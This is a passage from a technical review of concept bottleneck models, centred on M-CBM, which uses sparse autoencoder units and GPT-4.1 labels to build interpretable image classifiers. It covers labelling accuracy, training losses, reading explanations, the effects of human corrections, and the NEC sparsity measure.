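Their example is a person who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but diving into the ocean brings a diver closer to both. Without the concept of depth, the two familiar concepts appear to behave inconsistently.

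To detect this, Parisini and colleagues compare directions from a model trained on human concepts with directions from a sparse autoencoder. Let Z be the similarity between two human concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to one of the autoencoder's directions. The three are in conflict, or "frustrated", when

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

For the two distances, Z is negative because they normally move in opposite directions. Depth is negatively related to both, so S₁ × S₂ is positive and its sign differs from Z's.

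Ordinary geometric similarity counts every direction equally, including many that are irrelevant to the task. Parisini and colleagues instead weight each direction by how strongly it affects the prediction, using cases where the classifier is uncertain. In 50 simulations of a flat Earth and 50 of a round one, the weighted measure was significantly higher for the round Earth (p = 0.005), while ordinary similarity did not reliably distinguish the two (p = 0.12). The researchers also report detecting such conflicts in real language and image tasks, and found that adding the missing concept changed how the model represented the others.

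M-CBM has no comparable check. It selects units by how often they activate and how much they contribute to performance, and a language model then describes each one in existing words. This works for a concept like "white wingbars on gray wings". But if a unit captured something no dermatologist had noticed, the language model would probably give it the nearest familiar description, and the discovery would be easy to miss. This makes it harder to learn new concepts from the network, at least without an expert who studies the pictures behind each name.

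### Using the units directly

M-CBM uses the autoencoder only to propose concepts and select pictures for labelling. Making the autoencoder's units the bottleneck, as DN-CBM does, would be simpler, and two recent systems adopt that idea.

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, by Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), presents CB-SAE, a method that keeps an autoencoder's better units and adds new ones for concepts the user requests. The researchers started with an autoencoder of 65,536 units trained on CLIP features. They scored each unit on how well a phrase described its activity, and on whether forcing the unit on made a connected language model name that phrase when shown a blank picture. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where several of the researchers work, announced that the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026 had accepted the paper.

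In total, 18.84% of the units scored above average for both description and control. The cutoffs are averages, so this figure doesn't measure how many units are good in absolute terms. About 39% of units were above average for description and 44% for control, so about 17% would be above average for both if the two scores were unrelated. A unit that is easy to describe is therefore only slightly more likely than others to control the output in the way its description suggests. The autoencoder also lacked between 27% and 45% of the concepts on two lists made for ImageNet, although it was trained on ImageNet pictures.

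Kulkarni and colleagues kept about 30,000 units and trained the new ones to match CLIP's scores for the missing concepts. The average description score rose from 0.154 to 0.244, mostly because they deleted weak units; the retained ones already averaged 0.238. The added concepts improve coverage, but they again rely on a list written in advance and reproduce CLIP's mistakes in applying it. The researchers tested the system on steering text and image generators, not on classification, so there is no direct comparison with M-CBM.

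AnyBottle, which Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, introduced in October 2026, is closer to M-CBM in purpose. It aims to reproduce a black-box classifier, the "teacher", with as few autoencoder units as possible. In each round, the system:

1. finds the pictures on which the units chosen so far reproduce the teacher's output least well;
2. locates regions in those pictures that affect the teacher's answer but not the new model's;
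3. collects units that are active in those regions, and adds the one that best accounts for the remaining difference.

AnyBottle stops adding units when its accuracy is close enough to the teacher's or no longer improves. On five of six image collections, it needed 16 to 60 times fewer units than a classifier that used all the active ones, and its accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the teacher's. The exception was skin lesions, where it needed 135 units to reach 90% of its own full accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%. M-CBM has only 73 concepts for such images, perhaps partly because its backbone had trained on skin lesions while AnyBottle used a general one.

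De Santis and colleagues chose not to use the units this way because a unit's name is only a hypothesis about what it does, which is hard to verify. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, provide some evidence for this concern. They used CLIP to check whether the name proposed for a unit fitted that unit's pictures better than the names of other units did. Names from an earlier method passed 15% of the time, and names from their own method passed 45% of the time. The test is strict because several units may have almost the same meaning, but it was easier for their method, which proposed fewer names to compare. Stammer and colleagues name only the few dozen units they typically select and use a system that can test a name by editing pictures, but they still recommend that a person check the results.

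The two approaches handle a wrong name differently. Suppose a unit called "black mask across eyes" also responds to dark backgrounds. In a model built directly on the units, dark backgrounds would still affect the prediction, but the explanation would call them a mask. M-CBM trains a new detector on pictures labelled for the mask, so its score should match the name more closely if the labels are good. But if the original classifier did rely on dark backgrounds, M-CBM's explanation may no longer reveal it. AnyBottle would be more likely to preserve such a shortcut, as Stammer and colleagues acknowledge. That makes it better suited to auditing a classifier already in use, while M-CBM makes more sense as a replacement for one.

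## Naming the concepts and labelling the images

M-CBM's concept detectors learn from labels that a multimodal language model writes, so mistakes in naming or labelling can end up in the finished model's explanations. De Santis and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to name the concepts and label the images. They used it only before training, and the finished classifier runs without it.

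### How a unit gets its name

GPT-4.1 receives 20 pictures for each autoencoder unit that survived pruning. Ten are the pictures that activate the unit most strongly, with the responsible regions highlighted. The researchers find these regions by averaging the backbone's feature maps, which record where in the picture each feature is active, using the unit's decoder weights. The other ten do not activate the unit. Five are random, and five are those whose features most resemble the features of the activating pictures.

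The look-alikes help with fine distinctions. Suppose a unit responds to a black eye mask, and its ten strongest pictures all show small gray birds. If those pictures were compared with random photographs, "small gray bird" would describe them just as well as "black mask across eyes". A similar gray bird without a mask rules out "small gray bird".

GPT-4.1 then writes a short description of whatever the unit seems to respond to. The prompt forbids class names, and the researchers repeat the request if the answer contains one. Without this rule, a unit could be named "melanoma", and the explanation would only restate the diagnosis. The rule still allows descriptions that fit few other classes. For example, the model's top concept for an ImageNet picture of a bridegroom was "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet".

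Different units can receive nearly the same name. To find duplicates, the researchers put each name into a sentence that states the subject area, such as bird species, and convert the sentence to a list of numbers with an OpenAI text-embedding model. They merge names whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.98, where 1 is the maximum. This leaves 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet. (An open-weight model, InternVL3.5, wrote more generic names, so merging left only 195, 38 and 1,768.)

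A cutoff of 0.98 removes little more than rewordings, so overlapping concepts remain. The bridegroom explanation also lists "wedding dress bodice and upper skirt". Other names combine several properties, such as "atypical irregular dark brown to black blotches with asymmetric borders and variegated pigmentation". It is unclear how to label a lesion that has the blotches but not the asymmetric borders.

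### When the highlight misleads

In the skin-lesion model, some minor concepts for melanocytic nevus (a common mole) refer to skin tone. De Santis and colleagues think the highlighting probably caused this. Where a unit responded to the skin around a mole, the highlight fell on that skin and introduced slight visual artifacts, which GPT-4.1 over-interpreted.

The later steps can build this kind of naming error into the model. If a concept is wrongly named after skin tone, GPT-4.1 labels the images by skin tone and the new detector learns to measure it. The finished model could then use skin tone in a diagnosis even if the original classifier did not.

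An alternative is to black out everything except the responsible regions. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* compares this with overlaying a heatmap on the picture. Its researchers also named each unit by forcing it on while a language model looked at a blank picture. They examined the 300 units where these names differed most in quality from the names based on pictures the unit responded to. Many of these units responded to backgrounds, such as branches. For one of the two models tested, names based on heatmap overlays described an animal instead of the background in 125 of the 300 cases, compared with 19 for names based on blacked-out pictures.

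These cases were chosen to be difficult, so the error rate for ordinary units is probably much lower. Heatmaps also did slightly better on a different test, which checked whether pictures generated from a name activated the unit. Blacking out parts of a picture also removes context. Lanza and colleagues compensated by giving the language model the questions and answers that accompanied each picture. On a looser version of their CLIP test, which accepts a name among the five best matches, 79% of their names passed. The figure was 31% for the earlier method, which used only blacked-out pictures. M-CBM's image collections do not come with questions and answers.

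### How often automatic names are right

One way to test a name is to use it to predict the unit's activity on new pictures. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* does this for autoencoders trained on three image models. A language model reads captions for small patches of five strongly activating pictures and writes an explanation of the unit. It then uses the explanation to predict the unit's activity on ten other pictures, five strongly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the explanation doesn't help predict activity.

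Average scores for autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the type M-CBM uses, ranged from 0.15 to 0.35. The explanations therefore account for some of the units' behaviour but leave most of it unexplained. M-CBM's names may be better because GPT-4.1 works from the images themselves rather than from captions, which lose detail. Some units may also have no clear meaning to name.

In the small survey that accompanied this work, participants averaged 0.51 on a unit for branches and 0.63 on a unit for water, while the language model scored 0.66 and 0.88. Two units are too few to establish that language models are better at naming units, but the result gives no reason to expect that human-written names would solve the problem.

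De Santis and colleagues report no comparable score for M-CBM's names, but their labels could be used for a rough check. If a name fits its unit, GPT-4.1 should mark the concept as present in most of the pictures that activate the unit and in few of the others.

### Which pictures get labels

Labelling every ImageNet picture for every concept would take about 3.5 billion decisions. The researchers instead label up to 1,000 pictures per concept. They use the unit's activity to choose the pictures, because random selection would turn up very few examples of a rare concept.

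The researchers select up to 500 pictures that activate the unit. They choose from the strongest 5%, or take the 500 strongest if that group is too small. If fewer than 500 pictures activate the unit, they round that number down to a multiple of 25 and use that many. They then add an equal number of pictures that do not activate it, again half random and half look-alikes.

The bird collection is probably too small to supply 500 activating pictures for many concepts. With 7.66 units active per photograph, a concept has about 325 activating pictures on average. The average ImageNet concept has about 20,000, so GPT-4.1 labels only strong examples there, and the detector is trained on few weak ones.

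Both groups of examples are spread across classes. If every positive example of "yellow breast" came from one species of warbler, the detector could learn to recognise that species instead. Spreading the examples helps only when the unit responds to several classes.

GPT-4.1 labels 25 pictures at a time, in a 5 by 5 grid that mixes activating and non-activating ones. It also receives the concept's name and a reference grid of the 25 pictures that activate the unit most strongly. The reference grid helps with names such as "long tail" or "small nevus", which do not specify how long or how small.

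Each image-concept pair is labelled 1 if the concept is present, 0 if it is absent and −1 if it was not annotated. The detector trains only on pairs labelled 1 or 0. GPT-4.1 can mark a concept as absent from an image that activates the corresponding unit, so the labels depend on the concept's name rather than the unit's activity.

The third value matters because an unlabelled concept may well be present. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a human check of 453 picture-concept pairs, which showed that concepts the labelling system had not looked for could not be assumed absent. Classification accuracy would not reveal the mistake of counting missing labels as "absent": on ImageNet, a model that did so was 81.91% accurate, compared with 81.44% for one that ignored them.

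### Three tests against human labels

De Santis and colleagues tested the labelling against the crowdworkers' labels for Caltech's bird photographs. They dropped 19 attributes with fewer than 50 positive examples and had GPT-4.1 label 25 photographs for each of the other 293, or 7,325 in total.

In the first test, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels 65.91% of the time without the reference grid and 69.46% with it. The benefit could be smaller in M-CBM. The test used reference pictures that people had labelled as showing the attribute, whereas M-CBM uses the pictures that activate the unit most strongly, which may be less consistent.

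In the second test, GPT-4.1 labelled one photograph at a time, still with the reference grid. Agreement rose to 74.00%, about 4.5 percentage points higher than when it labelled 25 photographs together in a grid, but labelling them singly takes 25 times as many requests.

These percentages are a poor guide to GPT-4.1's accuracy, and the improvements between conditions are more informative. The human labels are noisy, and some distinctions are subjective, such as a red belly versus a rufous one, so when GPT-4.1 and the labels disagree, either could be wrong. The percentages also depend on the share of photographs that had each attribute, which the paper does not report. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of these attributes are absent from any one photograph, so always answering "no" scores well.

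Looking at the photographs seems to matter. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT assigned the standard bird attributes to each species as a whole. Its labels matched the human ones only 21.8% of the time. Random guessing on yes-or-no labels would match about half the time, so this figure probably measures something stricter than simple agreement. A bottleneck model trained on ChatGPT's labels was 68.5% accurate, compared with 74.3% for one trained on the human labels.

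The third test examined the effect of impure reference grids. A unit's strongest pictures may include some that show a different concept, and GPT-4.1 might label that concept too. For each attribute, the researchers replaced 5 of the 25 reference pictures with pictures of a second, randomly chosen attribute. The 25 pictures to be labelled included one planted picture with the second attribute but not the first. GPT-4.1 wrongly marked the first attribute as present in 23.2% of the planted pictures and 19.8% of ordinary negatives. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.157), and the researchers concluded that contamination has little effect.

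That conclusion is too strong for the data. There were only 293 planted pictures, so the difference amounts to about ten extra errors. The 95% confidence interval for the effect is from about 2 percentage points fewer errors to 8 points more. The test makes a very large effect unlikely, but it can't distinguish between no effect and a moderate one. It also has no comparison with clean reference grids, so it would miss contamination that made GPT-4.1 more lenient towards every picture.

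The test is also easier than M-CBM's real task because GPT-4.1 had the correct attribute name. In M-CBM, the name comes from some of the same pictures that fill the reference grid, so an impure unit can distort both the name and the grid.

None of the three tests measures how consistent GPT-4.1's mistakes are, although consistent mistakes do a detector far more harm than random ones.

### What it costs

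Naming costs about $0.02 per concept and labelling about $0.14. The totals below are based on those prices and the researchers' estimate that labelling takes two minutes per concept.

| | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions (ISIC2018) | Everyday objects (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |
| Naming | $5.56 | $1.46 | $52.96 |
| Labelling in grids | $38.92 | $10.22 | $370.72 |
| **Total** | **$44.48** | **$11.68** | **$423.68** |
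| Labelling time in grids | 9 hours | 2.4 hours | 88 hours |
| Labelling one picture at a time | $973 | $256 | $9,268 |

The true naming costs are slightly higher, because GPT-4.1 names the units before the researchers merge duplicates.

De Santis and colleagues call labelling pictures one at a time impractical for most applications. For ImageNet, for example, they say it would cost about $9,250 instead of $370 and take months instead of days. The argument is weak for smaller collections. A hospital converting a skin-lesion classifier could have every picture labelled separately for about $256, which is little to pay for better labels in a medical model.

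### Whether newer models label better

GPT-4.1 is now old, and newer models do better on some visual attributes. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested two generations of Google's Gemini Flash models on the same bird attributes. Between versions 2.0 and 3.5, accuracy rose from 47% to 61% on colour, from 56% to 65% on pattern and from 72% to 86% on bill length. It rose only from 53% to 56% on size, and fell from 49% to 47% on shape. Many of these questions listed every possible value as an option, so they were harder than M-CBM's yes-or-no questions. The noise in the human labels also limits the scores.

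Models also have trouble locating the parts of a bird. Rayeed and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models, using a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models averaged 0.57 on attributes such as wing colour but only 0.37 on questions about where body parts are and which are visible. The researchers suggest that a model may recognise a cardinal and infer that its wing is red without looking closely at the wing. If GPT-4.1 does this, it will make the consistent error of describing the typical member of a species, as the majority-vote labels in earlier bird models did.

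Even recent models struggle with small details. *ZoomGain* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2026) tests them on details that models missed in a full picture but could identify after zooming in. On the English attribute questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%, Gemini 3.6 Flash 51% and Claude Opus 5 48%. The test is hard by design, but the benefit of zooming in may explain why single pictures work better than grids for M-CBM, since each picture in a 5 by 5 grid gets a twenty-fifth of the area. Cropping to the relevant part of the bird might help further, although nobody has tried this with M-CBM.

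Labelling medical images also requires medical vocabulary. Yu and colleagues gave four open-weight models true-or-false questions on SkinCon, a dermatology image collection. The models scored between 60% and 68%, where guessing would score 50%. Simple classifiers trained on the same models' visual features scored between 70% and 81% on the harder task of choosing among the collection's 48 categories. The models evidently pick up visual differences that they can't connect to the correct medical terms. Yu and colleagues did not test GPT-4.1, but their result is a good reason to have a dermatologist check a sample of its labels before anyone relies on a skin-lesion model trained on them.

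## Training the bottleneck and reading an explanation

After GPT-4.1 labels the pictures, De Santis and colleagues train two layers on top of the frozen backbone, one after the other. The concept bottleneck layer turns backbone features into concept scores, which the final layer turns into a class. Both are single layers of weights, so they train quickly. On one Nvidia H200 processor, each stage took 5 to 20 minutes for birds and skin lesions and 5 to 10 hours for ImageNet.

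### Training the concept detectors

Each concept has its own detector, which multiplies every backbone feature by a weight and adds up the products. The result is the concept score, and a standard formula converts it to a probability ẑ. Training minimises

L_CBL = (1/|Ω|) Σ BCE(ẑ, z)

Here z is GPT-4.1's label, 1 for present and 0 for absent. Ω is the set of image-concept pairs that have a label, and |Ω| is the number of such pairs. The binary cross-entropy for one pair is

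BCE(ẑ, z) = −z log ẑ − (1 − z) log(1 − ẑ)

If the label is "present" and the detector gives a probability of 88%, the loss is 0.13. If the detector gives 12%, the loss is 2.12, so the loss is much larger for confident mistakes than for mild doubt.

The sum covers only Ω, so a photograph with a label for wingbars but none for bill shape trains the wingbar detector but not the bill detector. Photographs with no labels are not used in this stage.

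Most concepts have more "absent" labels than "present" ones, so a detector could get a low loss by nearly always predicting "absent". To counter this, the researchers weight each concept by its imbalance. In the usual form of this weighting, if a concept has 250 positive and 750 negative labels, the loss on each positive is multiplied by three. But this also inflates the detector's probabilities. In this example, it would give a probability of 50% to pictures that have only a 25% chance of showing the concept. Its probabilities are therefore more useful for ranking pictures than as literal estimates.

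### Fitting the sparse classifier

The second stage freezes the detectors and uses every training picture, with or without concept labels. It first standardises the scores. For each concept, it subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, so that every concept has mean 0 and the same spread. It then minimises

L_CLF = (1/|D|) Σ CE + λR

R = (1 − α) ½‖W‖₂² + α‖W‖₁

D is the training set and W is the table of weights from concepts to classes. CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class, so this part of the loss rewards accuracy. R is the elastic-net penalty, which combines the sum of the squared weights with the sum of their absolute values. De Santis and colleagues set α to 0.99, so the absolute values dominate.

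That choice makes the classifier sparse. The squared term barely pushes an already small weight towards zero, but the absolute term pushes just as hard at 0.01 as at 2. A concept keeps a non-zero weight for a class only if it improves the predictions enough to offset that push. The small squared term matters mainly for near-duplicate concepts. The absolute penalty is the same for one weight of 2 as for two weights of 1, while the squared penalty is lower for the even split. Raising λ removes more weights, and the researchers tune it until explanations are as short as they want.

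Standardising the scores also makes the penalty comparable across concepts. Without it, a concept with widely spread scores could have a large effect through a small weight, and so would be penalised less.

M-CBM is a sequential model in Koh and colleagues' terms, because its final layer learns from the detectors' scores rather than from the concept labels. Like the final layer in Schmalwasser and colleagues' test on artificial shapes, this layer can adapt to faulty detectors, so a correct prediction doesn't establish that the detectors identified the concepts correctly.

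### Reading one prediction

For one photograph of a great grey shrike, M-CBM predicted the correct species with 70% confidence. De Santis and colleagues list each main concept's contribution, which is its standardised score multiplied by its weight for the shrike class. They give only the products, so the scores and weights below are invented to show how each product could arise.

| Concept | Contribution | Possible score | Possible weight |
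|---|---|---|---|
| black mask across eyes | +4.64 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| gray body with white underparts | +1.75 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| white wingbars on gray wings | +1.60 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| dark cap with pale cheek | +0.30 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| light gray body, black wings | +0.23 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 273 other concepts combined | 0.0 | | |
| **Total** | **+8.52** | | |

The mask contributes 4.64, more than half of the total. But a score of 5.8 and a weight of 0.8 would give the same product, so a reader can't tell from the product alone whether the model found an unusually clear mask or gives masks an unusually large weight for this species.

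Two of the five concepts mention a gray body, so the list contains fewer independent reasons than it seems to.

The list also omits the other species' totals. The model's confidence depends on how far the shrike's total exceeds those of the other 199 species, after a fixed offset for each class is added. If one other species accounted for all the remaining 30%, it would be only 0.85 points behind, but if all 199 shared it equally, each would be about 6.1 points behind. M-CBM also gave a confidence of 70% to a melanoma whose contributions added up to only 7.51. Explaining why the model chose "shrike" over "mockingbird" requires the contributions to both classes, as in the invented example near the start of this article.

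### What "NOT" means

Some entries begin with "NOT", which marks a negative concept score. The melanoma explanation has two. "NOT uniform light-to-medium brown pigmentation with smooth, regular borders" contributed +1.03. Uniform pigmentation counts against melanoma, so its weight is negative and the negative score supports the diagnosis. "NOT scattered light brown pigmentation" contributed −0.03 because that concept's weight is positive, so the negative score counts slightly against melanoma.

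Because the scores are standardised, "NOT" in an explanation means that a concept scored below its average, which doesn't necessarily mean it is absent. Suppose a common concept has an average raw score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A picture with a raw score of 1 has a 73% probability of showing the concept, but its standardised score is −1, so the explanation lists the concept as "NOT". Conversely, if a rare concept has an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 2, a raw score of −1 becomes +1.5. The explanation then lists the concept as if it were present, although the detector gives it a probability of only 27%.

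"Dark cap with pale cheek" may be an example. A great grey shrike's crown is gray, not dark, but the concept could still score higher for this bird than for the average one. The detector could also be wrong. Printing each detector's probability beside the contribution would help readers distinguish these cases.

### Explaining a whole class

The weights also show which concepts generally count for or against each class, regardless of the input image. De Santis and colleagues draw them as bands running from concepts to classes and leave out weights between −0.1 and 0.1. "NOT" has a different meaning in these diagrams, where it marks a negative weight, so a high score for the concept counts against the class.

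On ImageNet, the classes "modem" and "radio" share concepts for antennas and for ports and switches. These concepts help the model distinguish both devices from other classes but do little to distinguish them from each other. To tell the two apart, the model relies mainly on indicator lights for modems and control knobs for radios. A person might give the same explanation, and someone who knew the devices could check it quickly.

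The skin-lesion model uses many more concepts for melanocytic nevus, the common mole, than for dermatofibroma, a rarer benign growth. The researchers suggest the difference comes from the number of training images. They consider the few concepts used for dermatofibroma reasonable given the dermatology literature.

Class-level explanations are useful for finding faults in a model before anyone uses it. The questionable skin-tone concepts for moles appeared in one of these diagrams. Class-level explanations can't show which reasons mattered for a particular patient, since that also depends on the patient's scores.

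### The misread lesion

In one of the paper's examples, the model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" in a skin lesion and incorrectly predicted basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When the researchers set that concept to zero, the prediction changed to the correct class.

Knab and colleagues say a bottleneck model can fail either by detecting concepts wrongly or by making a wrong prediction from correctly detected concepts. The lesion was misdiagnosed because the model detected a concept wrongly. An ordinary classifier would have given the same wrong diagnosis without showing where the error was.

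On the standardised scale, zero is the average score, so setting a concept to zero removes its contribution without adding evidence that the concept is absent. Koh and colleagues used more extreme values to correct bird concepts. They replaced the score of an absent concept with the 5th percentile of its training scores, and that of a present one with the 95th. For the lesion, using a low percentile instead of zero would probably have moved the prediction even further from carcinoma.

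The example shows that the concept was decisive, but it is weak evidence that corrections work in practice. Deleting the strongest reason for a prediction tends to weaken the prediction whether the reason is true or false. For example, deleting the mask would remove more than half of the shrike's total, even though that prediction was correct. The researchers also already knew the right diagnosis, whereas a user would have to notice unaided that the nests were missing, which takes training in reading close-up images of skin. Koh and colleagues expected corrections to be most useful where concepts are easier to identify than the answer, as wing colour is easier to identify than a bird's exact species.

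### Corrections across many pictures

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that correct thousands of predictions, although these experiments all used other bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. For knee x-rays, which their model graded from 0 to 3, correcting just two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird identification also improved substantially, but only after the simulated expert had corrected several groups of concepts, partly because the order was random and many corrections were irrelevant to the bird being identified. The bird results are optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake and all birds of a species had the same concept values.

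*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a larger test on ImageNet. The researchers raised the score of every concept labelled as present in a picture, and accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. The change fixed 41% of the wrong predictions and altered 2.7% of the right ones. When they shuffled which concept each label referred to, accuracy instead fell slightly below its original level, to 81.08%, so the benefit depended on raising the right scores. The test adjusted every labelled concept at once, which few users would do.

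*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes another experiment, closer to the lesion example, in which researchers suppressed concepts in misclassified pictures. They chose either the concept that contributed most, a high-contributing concept known to be absent, or a random one. Suppressing a random concept barely changed the model's confidence, so lowering just any score is not enough to change it much. A control like this would have made the lesion example more informative.

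M-CBM might respond to corrections less well than some of these models because its final layer is linear and learns from predicted scores. In Koh and colleagues' x-ray tests, corrections helped less when the final predictor was a single linear layer than when it was a small network, though they could not explain why. Corrections also helped less when the final predictor had learned from predicted scores rather than true concept values. Neither feature rules out useful corrections, since the bird models that improved also had linear final layers. De Santis and colleagues could test M-CBM's response to corrections directly, because GPT-4.1 has also labelled concepts in their test pictures.

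### When a correct change makes the answer worse

Koh and colleagues had already found that an x-ray model trained with too little emphasis on matching the concept labels became slightly less accurate when they replaced its predicted concepts with the true values.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied the more realistic case where a user corrects only some of the concepts. Their bird models had 50 named concepts and a side channel of 32 unnamed numbers for information the concepts missed. They trained models on 80 sets of concepts and corrected each model's concepts in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the average loss at any point before the last correction was higher than with no corrections.

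Even in models trained to do well once every concept had been corrected, 91.2% of the orders were harmful, though the harm was usually tiny. At its worst point, the loss averaged 0.0054 above its starting value, which corresponds to lowering the probability of the correct species by about half a percent of its value. These are averages over all test pictures, so the loss could rise much more for some pictures.

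Verghese and colleagues also use a toy model to prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the right answer is C + 3U, where C is a named concept, U is a hidden factor, and each is 0 or 1. The side channel stores 1 if the model's prediction for C differs from U, and 0 if they match. If C and U are both 1 but the model predicts that C is 0, the channel stores 1. The model then correctly computes U as 1 and answers 3, when the right answer is 4. If a user corrects C to 1, the channel still stores 1, which now implies that U differs from 1. The model therefore computes U as 0 and answers 1, so the accurate correction increases the error from 1 to 3.

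M-CBM has no side channel, so this mechanism doesn't apply to it directly, but fixing one error can still cause a wrong answer if that error was cancelling another. If one detector wrongly adds 2 points to the shrike's total and another wrongly removes 2, a user who fixes only the first leaves the total 2 points too low, and the answer may become "mockingbird". Verghese and colleagues also point out that correcting one concept but not the concepts that usually accompany it can produce a combination the final layer wasn't trained on. This can easily happen in M-CBM because its concepts overlap.

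Their remedy adds a penalty during training whenever one more correct concept value increases the loss. It reduced the share of harmful orders from 91.2% to 51.4% and the average worst harm to 0.0004, with almost no change in accuracy.

A month later, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, reproduced the reduction but attributed it to worse starting predictions and a weaker response to corrections of every kind. The penalised models had a higher loss before, during and after correction for all 80 concept sets, and starting from a worse prediction makes any later increase in loss look smaller. When Lai and colleagues held the starting predictions fixed, the penalised models kept only 8.5% of the harm from a first correction, but also only 9.3% of the benefit.

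A similar problem occurred in breast ultrasound, where the concepts were features that radiologists describe, such as the shape and margin of a lesion. Training against the worst possible set of corrections, instead of the average one, reduced harm in all 21 comparisons but reduced the benefit by more each time. The comparisons shared data and models, and the concept detectors were weak, so the size of the effect may not carry over to better models. An independent test on 146 cases found an effect in the same direction, but the result was also consistent with no difference.

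*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its models, which limit how much extra information their concepts carry, became steadily more accurate as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts. This is compatible with Verghese and colleagues' findings, because accuracy can rise while the loss briefly worsens by a few thousandths. Corrections usually help, but a user can't assume that each one will.

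### Where the explanation stops

As in every bottleneck model, the step from picture to concept score remains a black box. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no systematic way to check whether a detector learned its intended concept or relies on something that tends to occur with it. A ResNet averages its features over the whole picture before passing them on, so nothing forces the "black mask across eyes" detector to use the area around the eyes.

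Tests of other bird models suggest that this is a problem. Saralajew and colleagues built detectors that each used only a small patch of the picture, and found that the detectors for body, wing and tail concepts often used the head instead. They also covered the relevant body part in pictures given to another type of concept model, and the model's scores barely changed. They cite similar results from other teams. Saliency maps in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) linked wing pattern and leg colour to the whole bird. In a later test, label-free models' concept scores kept 87–90% of their value after the relevant region was deleted.

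The head problem arose in detectors trained on species-wide labels, which a detector can predict by recognising the species. M-CBM's labels describe individual pictures, so training more strongly favours responding to what is visible. Its detectors still depend on features that the backbone learned for telling species apart.

Bottleneck models can reduce reliance on irrelevant cues. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species appeared in one kind of place during training and another during testing. An ordinary network misidentified 63% of the test birds, compared with 48–50% for bottleneck models. A concept such as black wings occurs in many species, so it appears against many backgrounds, and the background is less useful for predicting it. But Koh and colleagues trained the whole network on the concepts. M-CBM keeps the original network's backbone, so if that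 network learned to rely on backgrounds, M-CBM's concept detectors are built on those features.

A detector that uses the wrong cue also makes human corrections less reliable. Saralajew and colleagues argue that the final layer learns what a score means from the scores it receives. If the "curved beak" score tracks the bird's overall appearance, the final layer uses it as evidence about the species. A person who changes the score after looking at the beak is then changing the final layer's information about overall appearance, even though the label mentions only the beak.

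For some of the detectors, De Santis and colleagues published the five test pictures that activate each one most strongly. These pictures can reveal a detector that responds to something unrelated to its concept, but not a mask detector that actually responds to gray birds, if those birds also have masks. A more direct test would be to paint out the mask in photographs of shrikes and see whether the detector's score falls.

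## Counting the concepts behind a prediction

De Santis and colleagues set the sparsity penalty to keep the explanation for the shrike short. A weaker penalty would have given a more accurate model with longer explanations. An accuracy figure for a concept bottleneck model therefore means little unless the reader also knows how many concepts the model used.

### Why accuracy alone is not enough

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* shows how much accuracy depends on the number of concepts. On ImageNet, the model it introduces was 17.9% accurate with five concepts per class, 34.6% with 10, 52.3% with 50 and 58.1% with no limit. A label-free model that used a version of CLIP trained on 20 times more data scored about the same with five concepts (17.4%) but reached 73.8% with no limit. The label-free model scored 34.0% with 10 concepts, so comparing that result with the first model's score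 at 50 would make the first model look far better.

A limit on concepts also curbs information leakage, which is a second reason to fix it before comparing models.

### The number of effective concepts

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, the paper that introduced the object-detector method of that name, proposed a standard measure of sparsity. The Number of Effective Concepts (NEC) is the average number of non-zero concept weights per class:

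NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0}

C is the number of classes and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of concept j for class i. The last term equals 1 if that weight is non-zero and 0 otherwise. The invented model that chose between a shrike and a mockingbird has an NEC of 3 because both classes have non-zero weights for all three concepts.

To reach a target NEC, the researchers start with a penalty strong enough to remove nearly every weight, then relax it in steps. They keep the version closest to the target and delete its smallest weights until the average matches it exactly. They chose 5 as the standard level so that users could easily inspect every concept behind a decision. They also report accuracy averaged over six levels, from 5 to 30. NEC is an average, so a few classes use noticeably more than five concepts even when NEC is 5.

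A simpler way to shorten an explanation is to leave the model unchanged and display only its five strongest concepts. To test what this hides, Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class in several bird classifiers and counted how many predictions changed. The deletion changed 49% of predictions in the label-free model and 81% in LaBo, so a user who saw only the top five concepts of those models would often miss evidence that decided the answer. Only 0.12% of predictions changed in the researchers' own model, but it already averaged five weights per class, so there was little left to delete.

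### Where NEC is too strict

NEC limits how many concepts the whole model can use, as well as the length of each explanation. With three classes and an NEC of 5, the final layer has 15 non-zero weights, so the model can use at most 15 concepts. A yes-or-no classifier with a single output can use only five.

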